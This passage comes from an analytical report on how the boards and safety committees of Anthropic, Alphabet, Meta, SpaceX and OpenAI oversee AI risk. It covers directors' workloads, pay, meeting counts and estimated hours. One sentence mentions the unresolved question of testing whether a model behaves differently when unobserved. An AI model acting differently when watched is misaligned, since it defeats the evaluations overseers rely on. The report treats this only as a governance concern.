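In its report on the filing, Reuters names Narasimhan and Liddell as the only members of the safety and risk committee but does not describe the committee's powers. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could set the Safety and Security Committee's powers in writing because the business grew out of a charity. Anthropic has been a company from the start, and a company's board can generally change the duties of its own committees.

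Delaware's corporate statute sets a committee's quorum at a majority of its members unless the company's own rules differ, so a committee of two can't meet without both members. If other work makes each member unavailable for four random weeks a year, there is about a 15% chance in any given week that the committee can't meet. For a committee of five that needs three people, like OpenAI's if the same rule applies, the chance is about 0.4%. Anthropic's full board could make the decision instead, but Dario and Daniela Amodei, who manage the people preparing the release, would then have votes.

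Both members joined the board in 2026, and neither has worked as an AI researcher. To understand a technical report, they would need either more time than a specialist like OpenAI's Zico Kolter or someone to explain it, and the people best able to explain it work for the company.

#### The case for Narasimhan

Anthropic's argument for Narasimhan is that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Daniela Amodei said he had been getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale" for years. Narasimhan trained as a doctor. He led drug development at Novartis and was its chief medical officer before becoming chief executive in 2018.

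The comparison with AI has some merit. A drugmaker must test a medicine in stages, show regulators the results before selling it, and keep collecting reports of harm afterwards. Its chief executive gets used to judging evidence from staff who want the product approved, and to accepting expensive delays. A safety committee needs the same habits when management presents test results a week before a planned launch.

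The experience doesn't transfer completely. No US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, so a committee that asks for more evidence can't rely on a legal requirement. Clinical trials also have settled methods for deciding whether a medicine works, while researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model would behave differently when it wasn't being watched.

#### The case about his time

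Novartis operates in around 120 countries and says its medicines reached more than 300 million patients in 2025. Running it is a full-time job, and Narasimhan has to do it from Basel, where a 9 a.m. committee call at Anthropic's San Francisco offices starts at 6 p.m.

Narasimhan also chairs Anthropic's compensation committee, which oversees executives' pay. The post is demanding because the company is newly listed and its pay is changing fast. Anthropic raised its chief financial officer's salary from $700,000 to $850,000 in December 2025 and to $1.25 million in February 2026, according to Financial Express's report on the prospectus. It also granted him nearly 1.9 million restricted stock units, which turn into shares if he stays. The committee's chair will have to defend decisions like these to public shareholders. If a dispute over executives' pay and worrying test results arrived in the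 same week, Narasimhan would have to handle both alongside his work at Novartis.

His experience is a good reason to have him on the board, but a weaker reason to make him half of the safety committee while he also chairs the compensation committee. Anthropic could reduce his workload and still benefit from his experience by adding Hastings to the safety committee or having someone else chair the compensation committee.

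Narasimhan's job could also keep him out of some discussions where his knowledge would help most. Anthropic has launched a product called Claude Science, set up a molecular biology laboratory and, in the month he joined, bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million in stock. If the committee had to decide whether safeguards against biological weapons should block some requests from drug researchers, Narasimhan would know more about the subject than anyone else on the board, but Novartis would have an interest in the answer. If he recused himself, Liddell would have to decide alone or pass the question to the full board.

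#### The rest of the board's work

Anthropic's four non-employee directors have committee work besides safety. Nasdaq requires an audit committee of at least three people, though a newly listed company has up to a year to comply. Anthropic wrote in its revised prospectus that independent directors fill all the seats on its audit and compensation committees. With three audit seats, at least two compensation seats and two safety seats, the four directors have at least seven committee seats to cover. Filling the vacancy would reduce that load.

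Anthropic's finances will take up much of its directors' time. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Directors have to study contracts of that size before they approve them.

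A limit on outside posts could protect some of the directors' time. The New York Stock Exchange requires most companies to publish governance guidelines, which is where such limits usually appear. Nasdaq doesn't, so any limit at Anthropic would be the company's own choice. Narasimhan would probably pass the usual tests. ISS objects when the chief executive of a listed company sits on more than two other listed companies' boards, and Anthropic's is the only one in his published biography. Swiss law also requires Novartis to set a maximum number of outside positions for its executives in its articles of association. These tests count companies, so they don't distinguish an ordinary director from one who also chairs a committee and is one of only two members of another.

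### What directors earn

Anthropic had no formal pay policy for non-employee directors until September 2026. Under the new policy, each director receives $100,000 a year in cash and, starting with the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock. Committee chairs receive another $30,000. Narasimhan's pay for a full year would therefore be $455,000, although the prospectus doesn't state what he will receive for 2026.

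These sums are weak evidence of how much directors work, because the pay is the same however many hours they put in. A director without a chair's fee would earn about $2,000 an hour by working four hours a week and about $800 an hour by working ten. Companies also tend to base directors' pay on what similar companies offer, so it reflects the size of the business more than the workload. The money is also unlikely to affect how these directors spend a busy week, since Narasimhan earns many times as much at Novartis and Hastings is a billionaire.

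Directors' stock may affect how they judge safety more than how long they work. Legal experts told NPR that the commercial demands of being a public company could cloud decisions that might hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Directors who hold stock would lose money if the price fell. The value of their stock also depends on things they don't control. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, so a holding could have gained about a third in value by the start of trading.

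### The trustees

Trustees' main job is to choose and remove the Class T directors, and they also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. They are not directors and don't vote on budgets, acquisitions or releases. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To remove him, they would have to persuade the board or change who sits on it. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

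All the trustees whose jobs are known have posts elsewhere:

- **Neil "Buddy" Shah**, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. He has been a trustee since June 2023.
- **Ben Bernanke**, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, is a distinguished fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in July.
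- **Richard Fontaine** is a national security expert who has run the Center for a New American Security, another think tank.
- **Christopher Stubbs** is a professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard and a former dean of science there. He joined in October 2026.

The fifth is probably Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who joined the Trust in January 2026, when he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

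Shah has the most commitments. He runs the health organisation, chairs the Trust, and will be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock. That stock would be worth roughly $55 billion at the offer price.

Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and Shah receives another $25,000 as chair. His $425,000 equals the stated value of an ordinary director's cash and stock combined, but trustees may not buy or hold Anthropic shares, and their pay can't depend on the company's profits or actions. A trustee who wanted directors willing to delay a profitable model would therefore lose no money if the share price then fell. Because the fee is fixed, it doesn't indicate how many hours a trustee works.

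NPR reported that Anthropic's seven founders can dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them, which limits the Trust's independence. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, said that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Trustees who know this may avoid a confrontation even when they have found the time to understand the risk.

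The trustees also have to judge whether the directors they choose are doing enough about AI risk, and none of the four above made a career in AI research. The blogger thezvi, who went through the prospectus in detail, wrote that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust may be able to pay for help, since Anthropic gave it $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026 and five trustees' fees for that period would come to about $1.5 million. The rest could cover staff, lawyers or outside experts, but the total doesn't show how much, if any, went to checking the company's safety work.

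## Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX: what proxy statements and filings show

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed companies that develop advanced AI models inside much larger businesses, so their directors also oversee search engines, social networks or rockets. Alphabet is the easiest to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic because its proxy statement lists every director's posts in one place.

### Who oversees Google DeepMind

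Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet. DeepMind has no published board of outside directors, so the part-time directors who oversee its AI risk sit on Alphabet's board.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) names ten directors. Seven are independent, and the other three are Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The table shows their posts on 6 April 2026. Alphabet nominated all ten for re-election in June and would have to report any later change to the SEC. Alphabet labels the private and nonprofit posts "selected", so the table's column for them may be incomplete.

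| Director | Main job | Other listed boards | Other posts | Committees | Director since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Co-founder, Google | – | Carl Victor Page Memorial Foundation | Executive (chair) | 1998 (28 years) |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google | – | Sergey Brin Family Foundation | Executive | 1998 (28 years) |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Alphabet and Google | – | Pichai Family Foundation | Executive | 2017 (9 years) |
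| John Hennessy | Professor and former president, Stanford University | – | Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation; Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering Foundation | Chair of the board; governance (chair) | 2004 (22 years) |
| Frances Arnold | Professor, California Institute of Technology | Generate Biomedicines; Illumina (due to leave in May 2026) | Advisory boards at Applied Materials and Stanford | Governance | 2019 (7 years) |
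| Marty Chávez | Partner and vice chairman, Sixth Street | – | Broad Institute; Stanford School of Medicine | Audit; risk and compliance | 2022 (4 years) |
| John Doerr | Chair, Kleiner Perkins | DoorDash | Climate Imperative Foundation; advisory council at Stanford | Compensation | 1999 (27 years) |
| Roger Ferguson | Chief investment officer, Red Cell Partners | Corning; Klarna | Council on Foreign Relations (fellow); Smithsonian Institution; Group of Thirty | Audit (chair); risk and compliance (chair) | 2016 (10 years) |
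| Ram Shriram | Managing partner, Sherpalo Ventures | Yubico | Stanford Health Care | Compensation | 1998 (28 years) |
| Robin Washington | President and chief operating and financial officer, Salesforce | Salesforce | Stanford Health Care; advisory bodies at the University of Michigan | Compensation (chair); audit; risk and compliance | 2019 (7 years) |

None of Alphabet's seven independent directors is chief executive of another listed company. One of them, Shriram, runs another company (his own investment firm), compared with five of the ten non-employee directors at OpenAI. Four of the Alphabet directors (Chávez, Doerr, Ferguson and Shriram) work at investment firms, whose stakes in technology companies can also create conflicts of interest.

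Alphabet's independent directors have served for an average of 15 years. Long service saves directors such as Doerr and Shriram time, because they already know how Google makes money. It helps less with AI risk, because tests of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack are only a few years old, and a director who joined in 1998 has to learn about them just as a new one does.

### The committee responsible for AI risk

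Alphabet's audit committee did most of the board's work on risk until October 2025, when the board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee. This is the closest Alphabet has to a committee for AI risk. Under its charter (*Risk and Compliance Committee*), it helps the board oversee "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". The charter doesn't mention AI, but Alphabet told shareholders that the committee's work includes AI risks "as needed".

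The charter also excludes any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly. That exclusion could cover AI, which Alphabet says the full board oversees. If someone stole a Gemini model, the full board would be responsible for cybersecurity, the audit committee for the reliability of Alphabet's infrastructure, and the risk committee for legal and policy consequences. Each group could assume that another was asking what the thieves might do with the model.

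The risk committee can investigate whatever it considers necessary, with access to all of Alphabet's records and employees. It can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and managers responsible for risk can contact it at any time. A determined member could use these powers to learn much more than management presents. But unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the committee has no power under its charter to stop a model's release. A member who wanted to delay a Gemini model would have to persuade management or the full board. Page and Brin sit on that board and have long held most of the votes that elect it. According to Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), a Class B share carries ten votes and a Class A share carries one.

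A separate risk committee should give the subjects it covers more time. In a Bloomberg Law commentary on Alphabet's change, a writer who had worked with such a committee said it helped not to compete with finance for attention. The benefit is smaller at Alphabet because the same three directors make up both the risk and audit committees. They now meet separately on risk, in addition to their audit committee meetings, of which there were thirteen in 2025.

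Some shareholders doubt that anyone on the board has clear responsibility for AI. At the June 2026 meeting, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), acting for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, led a proposal to add AI, including its risks to human rights, to the audit committee's charter. *Shareholder Proposal Number 12 Regarding Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) Board Oversight* (2026), published by the investor coalition ICCR, sets out the supporters' case. SHARE (2026) objected that in October 2025 the board had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's duties, leaving no committee clearly responsible for them. According to the proposal, Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had each given oversight of AI or its risks to at least one committee.

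Alphabet's board recommended a vote against the proposal. It argued that the full board regularly discusses AI strategy, so all ten directors share responsibility for it, and that broad committee duties let directors respond as new risks appear. This argument is reasonable for strategy, since AI affects nearly everything Alphabet does, but weaker for safety, because a board can discuss AI at every meeting and cover only data centres and new products. If a committee's charter names AI risk, its chair has to put the subject on the agenda, and shareholders can ask why if it isn't there.

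Still, the proposal would have changed less than it seems, because the same three people sit on both the audit committee and the risk committee. The proposal also focused on human rights, and only its general wording on AI strategy and policy covered dangers such as models that help with cyberattacks.

The board also told shareholders that its technical expertise made new charter language unnecessary. It first cited the co-founders and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They know a great deal about AI, but the independent directors are supposed to check the business that Pichai runs and the co-founders built.

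### The committee's three members

**Roger Ferguson** chairs the risk and audit committees. He was vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve from 1999 to 2006 and ran TIAA, a large financial services company, until 2021. The Federal Reserve supervises banks, so he should know how to look for risks that managers have missed or played down.

Roger Ferguson, 74, no longer runs a company but is chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners, a venture-capital firm, and sits on the boards of the glassmaker Corning and the payments company Klarna. He is also a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a regent of the Smithsonian Institution. He has left the boards of three other listed companies in the past five years, so he is probably less busy than he was. His two chair roles at Alphabet are a problem mainly if an accounting question and a serious AI incident arise at once, because he would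 have to lead the board's work on both.

**Marty Chávez** is probably the member best able to read a technical report without help. He has a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences, and he co-founded a software company before becoming chief information officer and then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs. He has also been a director of Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new drugs.

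Chávez is a sitting executive, as partner and vice chairman of the global asset manager Sixth Street, and a director of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. But he sits on no listed company's board other than Alphabet's, where he doesn't chair a committee. He left the boards of Recursion and the bank Santander within the past five years.

Robin Washington probably has the least free time of the three. She is president, chief operating officer and chief financial officer of Salesforce, a business-software company. Most large companies give the last two jobs to different people. At Alphabet she sits on three committees and chairs the one that sets executives' pay.

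Washington started at Salesforce in March 2025, when she had been on Alphabet's board for almost six years. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director whose job changes materially should tell the chair of the board, and the governance committee then considers whether the director still meets the criteria for membership. The proxy statement doesn't report what the committee concluded in her case. She kept her existing seats, and seven months later the board also appointed her to the new risk committee.

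Salesforce publishes its results about a month after Alphabet, so she doesn't prepare both at once. But Alphabet usually reports in the last days of Salesforce's quarter, when a chief operating officer is trying to close sales. Salesforce also sells AI agents to businesses, as Google does, so she may have to recuse herself from some discussions of Google's products.

Two of the committee's three members therefore have full-time executive jobs, and the third has an investment job and sits on the boards of two other listed companies. At OpenAI, only one of the five members of the Safety and Security Committee runs a company.

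Two other Alphabet directors look better suited to the work. Hennessy, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, sits on no other listed company's board. Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, uses AI to design enzymes, which would help her judge whether a model could assist someone making a biological weapon. Hennessy chairs the board, and the governance committee is the only committee either of them sits on. Both may attend any committee's meetings, but appointing either to the risk committee would give it a specialist who is expected to read the papers for every meeting.

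### Meta

Meta reorganised its board committees in 2025. In its proxy statement, Meta (2026) described a risk and strategy committee, which oversees "core strategic business risks and opportunities", and an audit and privacy committee, whose work includes the accounts, the privacy programme and products' compliance with regulation. Neither description mentions AI, but Meta wrote that the full board would stay focused on developments in AI.

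A decision about a dangerous model could reasonably go to either committee, but the risk and strategy committee seems more likely because many AI risks aren't yet a matter of legal compliance. Combining risk with strategy means the directors who discuss a product's prospects also hear about its dangers. But the same meetings also cover expansion plans, which come with deadlines and budgets, and this leaves less time to discuss the dangers.

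Meta's outside directors include many more chief executives than Alphabet's. After two appointments in April 2025, six of the fourteen ran other companies: Patrick Collison (the payments company Stripe), John Elkann (the investment company Exor), Drew Houston (Dropbox), Hock Tan (the chip maker Broadcom), Dana White (the martial-arts promoter UFC) and Tony Xu (the delivery company DoorDash). The board has changed since, so the current number may differ slightly. Meta's investor website lists each director's biography and committee seats, so readers can update the count between proxy statements.

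Elkann had the most visible commitments of the six. Besides running Exor, he chaired the carmakers Ferrari and Stellantis, so with Meta he sat on four listed boards. The boards of Alphabet and Meta were also connected through DoorDash, which Xu runs. Alphabet's Doerr is a DoorDash director, so he was helping to supervise Xu while Xu sat on Meta's board. This connection takes up little of either man's time, but it gives both more subjects they can't discuss freely.

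Meta's directors also have less power than one might expect of a board with so many experienced executives, because Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes.

### SpaceX

SpaceX is best known for rockets and for Starlink, its satellite internet service. It became an AI developer in February 2026, when it bought xAI, which makes the Grok models. xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025, so SpaceX's board oversees the rocket and satellite business, the AI business and the social network. In its second amended prospectus, SpaceX (2026) compared Grok with the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported that its two Colossus data centres provide about one gigawatt of computing power.

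SpaceX's outside directors have a lot to supervise besides AI. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported a net loss of $4.9 billion across the combined business for 2025 and another $4.27 billion for the first three months of 2026. Astronauts travel on the company's spacecraft, and governments use its satellites. A director with a day a month for SpaceX could spend all of it on finances, spacecraft and satellites, without reviewing Grok's safety tests.

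SpaceX shares began trading in June 2026. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, and the investor Antonio Gracias had already been directors for years. Reuters' *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026) reported that Roelof Botha joined the board as an independent director on 16 June and was on its audit committee from the start. Botha used to lead the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital and has sat on the boards of several listed companies.

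#### Elon Musk's posts

At SpaceX, the chief executive has more competing demands on his time than any outside director. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board. He is also chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, and he founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company. When Tesla's board gave him a large stock award in August 2025, it acknowledged that the other demands on his time and attention were extensive.

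Musk's workload is relevant to AI risk because a chief executive decides what the board sees. If he worked 80 hours a week and split them equally between Tesla and SpaceX, he would have 40 hours for SpaceX. If he then split those equally among rockets, Starlink, X and xAI, he would have ten hours a week for xAI, which competes with companies whose chief executives work on little else. He probably doesn't divide his time so evenly, and a capable deputy could manage the safety work. But if a director asked him why a test had failed, he might not know.

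His roles also create work for other directors. SpaceX's prospectus featured two joint projects with Tesla: Terafab, a planned chip factory, and Macrohard, an AI software venture. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers Tesla closely and often critically, pointed out that neither project had binding terms. Musk will be chief executive of both companies when they negotiate those terms, so SpaceX's outside directors will have to check that the contracts are fair to SpaceX instead of leaving them largely to him.

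Outside directors have little power to make Musk spend more time on xAI. His Class B shares let him elect a majority of SpaceX's board, and he elects the rest as long as he holds most of the combined votes. SpaceX is therefore a controlled company, as Anthropic is, and it told investors it would use Nasdaq's exemptions from some governance rules. A director who insisted that Musk choose between his companies would need his support to be re-elected.

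### Written limits on board seats

Alphabet's guidelines limit directors to four listed boards, including Alphabet's. The limit is three for Alphabet's own chief executive, Pichai, who sits on no other listed board. An independent director who runs another listed company may still sit on four.

All of Alphabet's directors are within the limit. Ferguson is closest to it, with three board seats. Arnold also had three in April 2026, but she was due to leave the board of the gene-sequencing company Illumina in May. Doerr, Shriram and Washington have two each, and Hennessy and Chávez sit only on Alphabet's board.

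Private companies and nonprofits don't count towards the four. Six of Alphabet's seven independent directors hold a post at Stanford University or its health system, and none of those posts affects the total. Under the guidelines, directors are instead expected to make sure that none of their other commitments, including jobs, "materially interfere" with their work for Alphabet. Directors first apply this standard to themselves, and the governance committee then reviews their commitments regularly. The committee's two members, Hennessy and Arnold, are among the directors under review, and until May Arnold was as close to the limit as Ferguson.

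Alphabet describes the guidelines as a flexible framework that isn't legally binding. Their list of standing committees omits the risk committee, although the board last revised the guidelines on 28 January 2026, three months after it created that committee.

Meta and SpaceX are also listed on Nasdaq, so any limit they set on directors' board seats is voluntary, as at Anthropic. Elkann's four seats in 2025 would have put him exactly at Alphabet's maximum. A limit at SpaceX would have little effect without Musk's agreement, because he elects the board that would enforce it.

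Alphabet's rule is stricter than ISS's usual limit of five boards for most directors, but looser than its limit of three for chief executives of listed companies. Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, has generally objected to executives who sit on more than one outside board.

Limits like these are easy to check, because anyone can count seats in a proxy statement. They also catch extreme cases, such as a professional director with seven boards. But seat counts are a poor measure of a director's other work. Chávez counts as having one seat and Washington two, although both have full-time executive jobs. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and is one of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, would also count as having one, and Musk two. Ferguson has the most seats of the five, with three, but he is the only one who no longer has a senior executive job at a large company.

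The number of board seats a director holds can fall while the work stays the same. Before March 2025, SpaceX, xAI and X were three separate companies, and Musk ran or controlled all of them. Mergers then combined them into one company, which still had rockets, chatbots and a social network to manage. None of the three was listed at the time, so a limit on listed boards wouldn't have counted any of them.

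A limit also ignores committee work, as it would for Narasimhan. Washington's seat at Alphabet comes with three committees and Shriram's with one, but each seat counts once. Even a director with plenty of time for Alphabet may spend little of it on AI risk. The risk committee's charter requires at least four meetings a year. If the committee held four three-hour meetings and divided the time equally among six subjects, such as competition law, privacy and AI, its members would spend two hours a year on AI, whatever their outside commitments, unless one of them asked for more.

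## Meetings, attendance and hours: what is reported and what can be estimated

Alphabet and Meta publish how often their boards met and which directors missed more than a quarter of their meetings. OpenAI has to include an estimate of its directors' weekly hours in the nonprofit's tax return. Anthropic and SpaceX listed their shares only in 2026 and haven't yet had to publish either figure. No company reports how long its directors spend on AI risk, so that time has to be estimated.

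### Meetings in 2025

The counts below come from the latest proxy statements of Alphabet and Meta (Meta, *Proxy Statement*, 2026), which the companies sent shareholders in April 2026.

| Company | Board or committee | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Full board | 8 |
| Alphabet | Audit | 13 |
| Alphabet | Risk and compliance (from October) | 1 |
| Alphabet | Compensation | 5 |
| Alphabet | Governance | 4 |
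| Alphabet | Executive | 0 |
| Meta | Full board | 8 |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight (until June) | 6 |
| Meta | Privacy and product compliance (until June) | 3 |
| Meta | Audit and privacy (from June) | 5 |
| Meta | Risk and strategy (from June) | 2 |
| Meta | Compensation, nominating and governance | 6 |

The number of meetings a director has to attend depends on which committees they sit on. If Alphabet's directors held the same seats all year, Robin Washington had 27 meetings to attend, Roger Ferguson and Marty Chávez had 22 each, and John Hennessy and Frances Arnold had 12 each.

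Alphabet also reports how often directors approved something by signing a resolution instead of meeting. The compensation committee did this 18 times and the audit committee eight times. Some of these resolutions were probably routine, and members may have discussed others by phone first, so it's hard to say how much work they involved.

Alphabet's risk and compliance committee, the closest the company has to a committee for AI risk, met once in the three months after the board created it. That is in line with the four meetings a year its charter requires, but it means the committee had one meeting in 2025 to cover all of Alphabet's legal, policy, reputational and operational risks.

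Meta's audit and privacy committee has the clearest written duty for AI of the company's board committees. Its detailed list of duties in the proxy statement includes overseeing product compliance in cybersecurity and generative AI, though the letter that opens the statement doesn't mention AI when describing the committees. The committee's five meetings also had to cover the accounts, the outside auditor, youth safety, and a privacy programme that Meta runs under a Federal Trade Commission order.

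Neither company had to publish a meeting count for its risk committee, and Anthropic could leave out its safety and risk committee when it publishes its first counts, probably in 2027. SpaceX should publish its first counts that year too. OpenAI told the tax authorities that it documents its board and committee meetings when they happen, but the form has no question about how many there were.

### What attendance shows

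All of Alphabet's directors attended at least 75% of their board and committee meetings in 2025. At Meta, every director did except John Elkann and Dana White, who each attended at least 70%. Meta attributed their absences to "unavoidable conflicts".

The meeting counts allow a closer guess. If Elkann sat on the compensation committee all year, he had 14 meetings and attended ten, the only number that puts his attendance between 70% and 75%. If White joined the risk and strategy committee when Meta set it up, he had ten meetings and attended seven. Each would have cleared the 75% threshold by attending one more meeting.

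Limits on board seats are meant for directors like Elkann, who runs one listed company and chairs two others. White also runs a company but sits on no other listed board. The other four Meta directors who ran companies in 2025 (Patrick Collison, Drew Houston, Hock Tan and Tony Xu) reached 75% attendance. Two of the six directors who ran companies fell short, and none of the others did. This fits the idea that executives have trouble finding time, but the evidence is thin because only two people missed the threshold, each by one meeting.

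A disclosure that a director attended more than 75% of meetings is even less informative. Alphabet would have reported Washington's attendance in the same words whether she had missed six of her 27 meetings or none.

Attendance also doesn't measure preparation. Suppose a board meets eight times a year for five hours, and each meeting's papers take ten hours to read. A director who attends every meeting and reads nothing works 40 hours a year. Another who reads everything but misses three meetings works 105 hours. The company has to name the second director because he attended only 63% of the meetings, while it reports perfect attendance for the first.

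Other directors can usually tell who has read the board papers. Meta hires an outside party to interview each director every year about how the board, its committees and individual directors are performing. The results go to the board but not to shareholders. Alphabet says its guidelines list the "ability to devote sufficient time to attendance at and preparation for Board meetings" among the criteria for choosing directors, but they don't state how much time is sufficient.

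### The hours on OpenAI's tax return

The only published hours for directors at any of these companies are on the OpenAI nonprofit's Form 990. The 2024 form covers a year when the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation, before the recapitalization created a separate board for OpenAI Group. The related organisations in the table below include the for-profit business.

| Person | Role in 2024 | Weekly hours, nonprofit | Weekly hours, related organisations | Pay from related organisations |
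|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of the board | 5 | 0 | $140,000 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | 5 | 0 | $140,000 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | 5 | 0 | $140,000 |
| Larry Summers | Director | 5 | 0 | $143,702 |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | 5 | 0 | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | Director | 5 | 0 | $127,500 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director from June | 5 | 0 | $99,030 |
| Zico Kolter | Director from August; chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | 5 | 0 | $53,494 |
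| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | 5 | 35 | $65,638 |
| Chris Clark | Treasurer and secretary | 10 | 30 | $166,484 |

Five hours a week, or 260 hours a year, is a useful rough indication of what OpenAI considered a normal commitment, but it isn't a credible measurement of the hours each person worked.

All eight outside directors have the same figure, five hours, although their jobs differed. Taylor chaired the board. D'Angelo and Seligman were on the SSC, which spent 90 days in 2024 developing recommendations in five areas, including security and the company's safety frameworks. Summers wasn't on the committee. The eight directors are very unlikely to have all averaged exactly five hours.

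The hours reported for employees also look like conventions. Altman's add up to 40 a week, although very few people run a company like OpenAI in that time. Clark's also add up to 40. OpenAI reported 40 for Greg Brockman, its president and a former director, even though he took several months of leave that year.

The zero hours reported for related organisations are also odd, because the directors received all their pay from those organisations. OpenAI probably counted all their board work on the nonprofit's line, since there was only one board to serve on. If so, the five hours include overseeing the business. If OpenAI left that work out, the real total was higher.

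The figure of five hours a week for Kolter, who chairs the committee that can stop a model's release, shows another ambiguity. He joined in August and served for about 21 weeks of 2024. If five hours is his average over those weeks, he worked about 105 hours that year. If it is his average over the whole year, he worked 260 hours, or about 12 a week while he served.

The hours on page 7 of the return are OpenAI's own estimates. Altman, the chief executive, signed the return and so vouched for the hours of the directors who supervise him. OpenAI told the IRS that all board members received a complete copy before filing. This gave them a chance to correct their hours, but a busy director has little reason to dispute the figure.

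Directors' pay doesn't show how many hours they work either. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database of the nonprofit's tax returns, lists no pay for any outside director in 2023. D'Angelo joined the board in 2018 and was unpaid until 2024, when he received $140,000. OpenAI may have started paying because it expected more work from its directors, or because new directors expected to be paid.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that the tax forms were not well suited to capturing OpenAI's activities. He was discussing whether the organisation serves its charitable mission, but the same caution applies to directors' hours. The forms suit a charity whose volunteers help a few afternoons a month, but they have no place to record, for example, that a director spent 40 hours on one model release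 and none on the next.

The figures are also old by the time they appear. Altman signed the 2023 return on 13 November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), and the 2024 return on 17 November 2025. The New York Times used a newer filing, available by December 2026, to report that the OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion in assets, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026). If that filing is the 2025 return, it covers the last two months of that year, when most of the nonprofit's directors began to serve on two boards. It could show whether OpenAI moved any of their hours to the line for related organisations.

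### How long one board takes

The National Association of Corporate Directors, which surveys directors of US listed companies, reported averages of about 245 hours a year per board in the late 2010s. This is close to OpenAI's 260, or five hours a week, which OpenAI may have chosen because it's the usual answer.

The survey figure relies on directors' reports of their own hours, which they have reason to overstate. The surveys are also several years old, and most of the companies in them change more slowly than an AI developer.

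Alphabet's meeting counts allow a rough check on directors' hours. If a board meeting lasts five hours, a committee meeting lasts two, and each hour in a meeting needs two hours of preparation, Washington's 27 meetings would take 234 hours a year, Chávez's 22 would take 204, and Arnold's 12 would take 144. The estimates below use 250 hours, which is plausible for a director on several committees and high for a director on one.

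### A worked estimate

The calculation has two steps:

- **Hours left for this board** = yearly working capacity − main job − other boards
- **Hours for AI risk** = hours actually given to this board × share of its work that concerns AI risk

The hours a director actually gives can't exceed the hours left, but they can be far below them.

The table applies this to two invented directors, a chief executive of another company who sits on one other board and a retired executive who sits on two. Apart from the 250 hours per board, the inputs are judgements, chosen to be reasonable and easy to change.

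| | Sitting chief executive | Retired executive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly working capacity | 3,500 hours (70 a week for 50 weeks) | 2,000 hours (40 a week for 50 weeks) | Judgement |
| Main job | 3,000 hours (60 a week) | 0 | Judgement |
| Other boards | 250 hours (one board) | 500 hours (two boards) | Survey benchmark |
| Hours left for this board | 250 | 1,500 | Arithmetic |
| Hours actually given | 250 | 250 | Survey benchmark |
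| Share of the work on AI risk | 25% | 25% | Judgement |
| Hours for AI risk | About 62 | About 62 (at most 375) | Arithmetic |

In an ordinary year, the two directors spend the same time on AI risk, although the chief executive has just enough hours for a typical board commitment and the retired executive has six times as many as he needs. If they decided that the board's safety work needed twice the attention, he could use his spare hours, but she would have to take the time from her company, her other board or her sleep.

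Sixty-two hours a year is a little over an hour a week. Suppose that, to oversee a major model release properly, a director needs ten hours to read the test results and three to discuss them. Four releases a year would take 52 hours, leaving ten for everything else, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring those the company uses internally.

The 25% share is the weakest input, because no company publishes such a figure. A board at OpenAI or Anthropic also handles financing, contracts for computing power, executive pay, lawsuits and acquisitions. A quarter seems high for a director who isn't on a safety committee and low for one who is. At Alphabet, where the board also oversees a search engine and an advertising business, 5% might be closer, or about 12 hours a year.

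### How the results change

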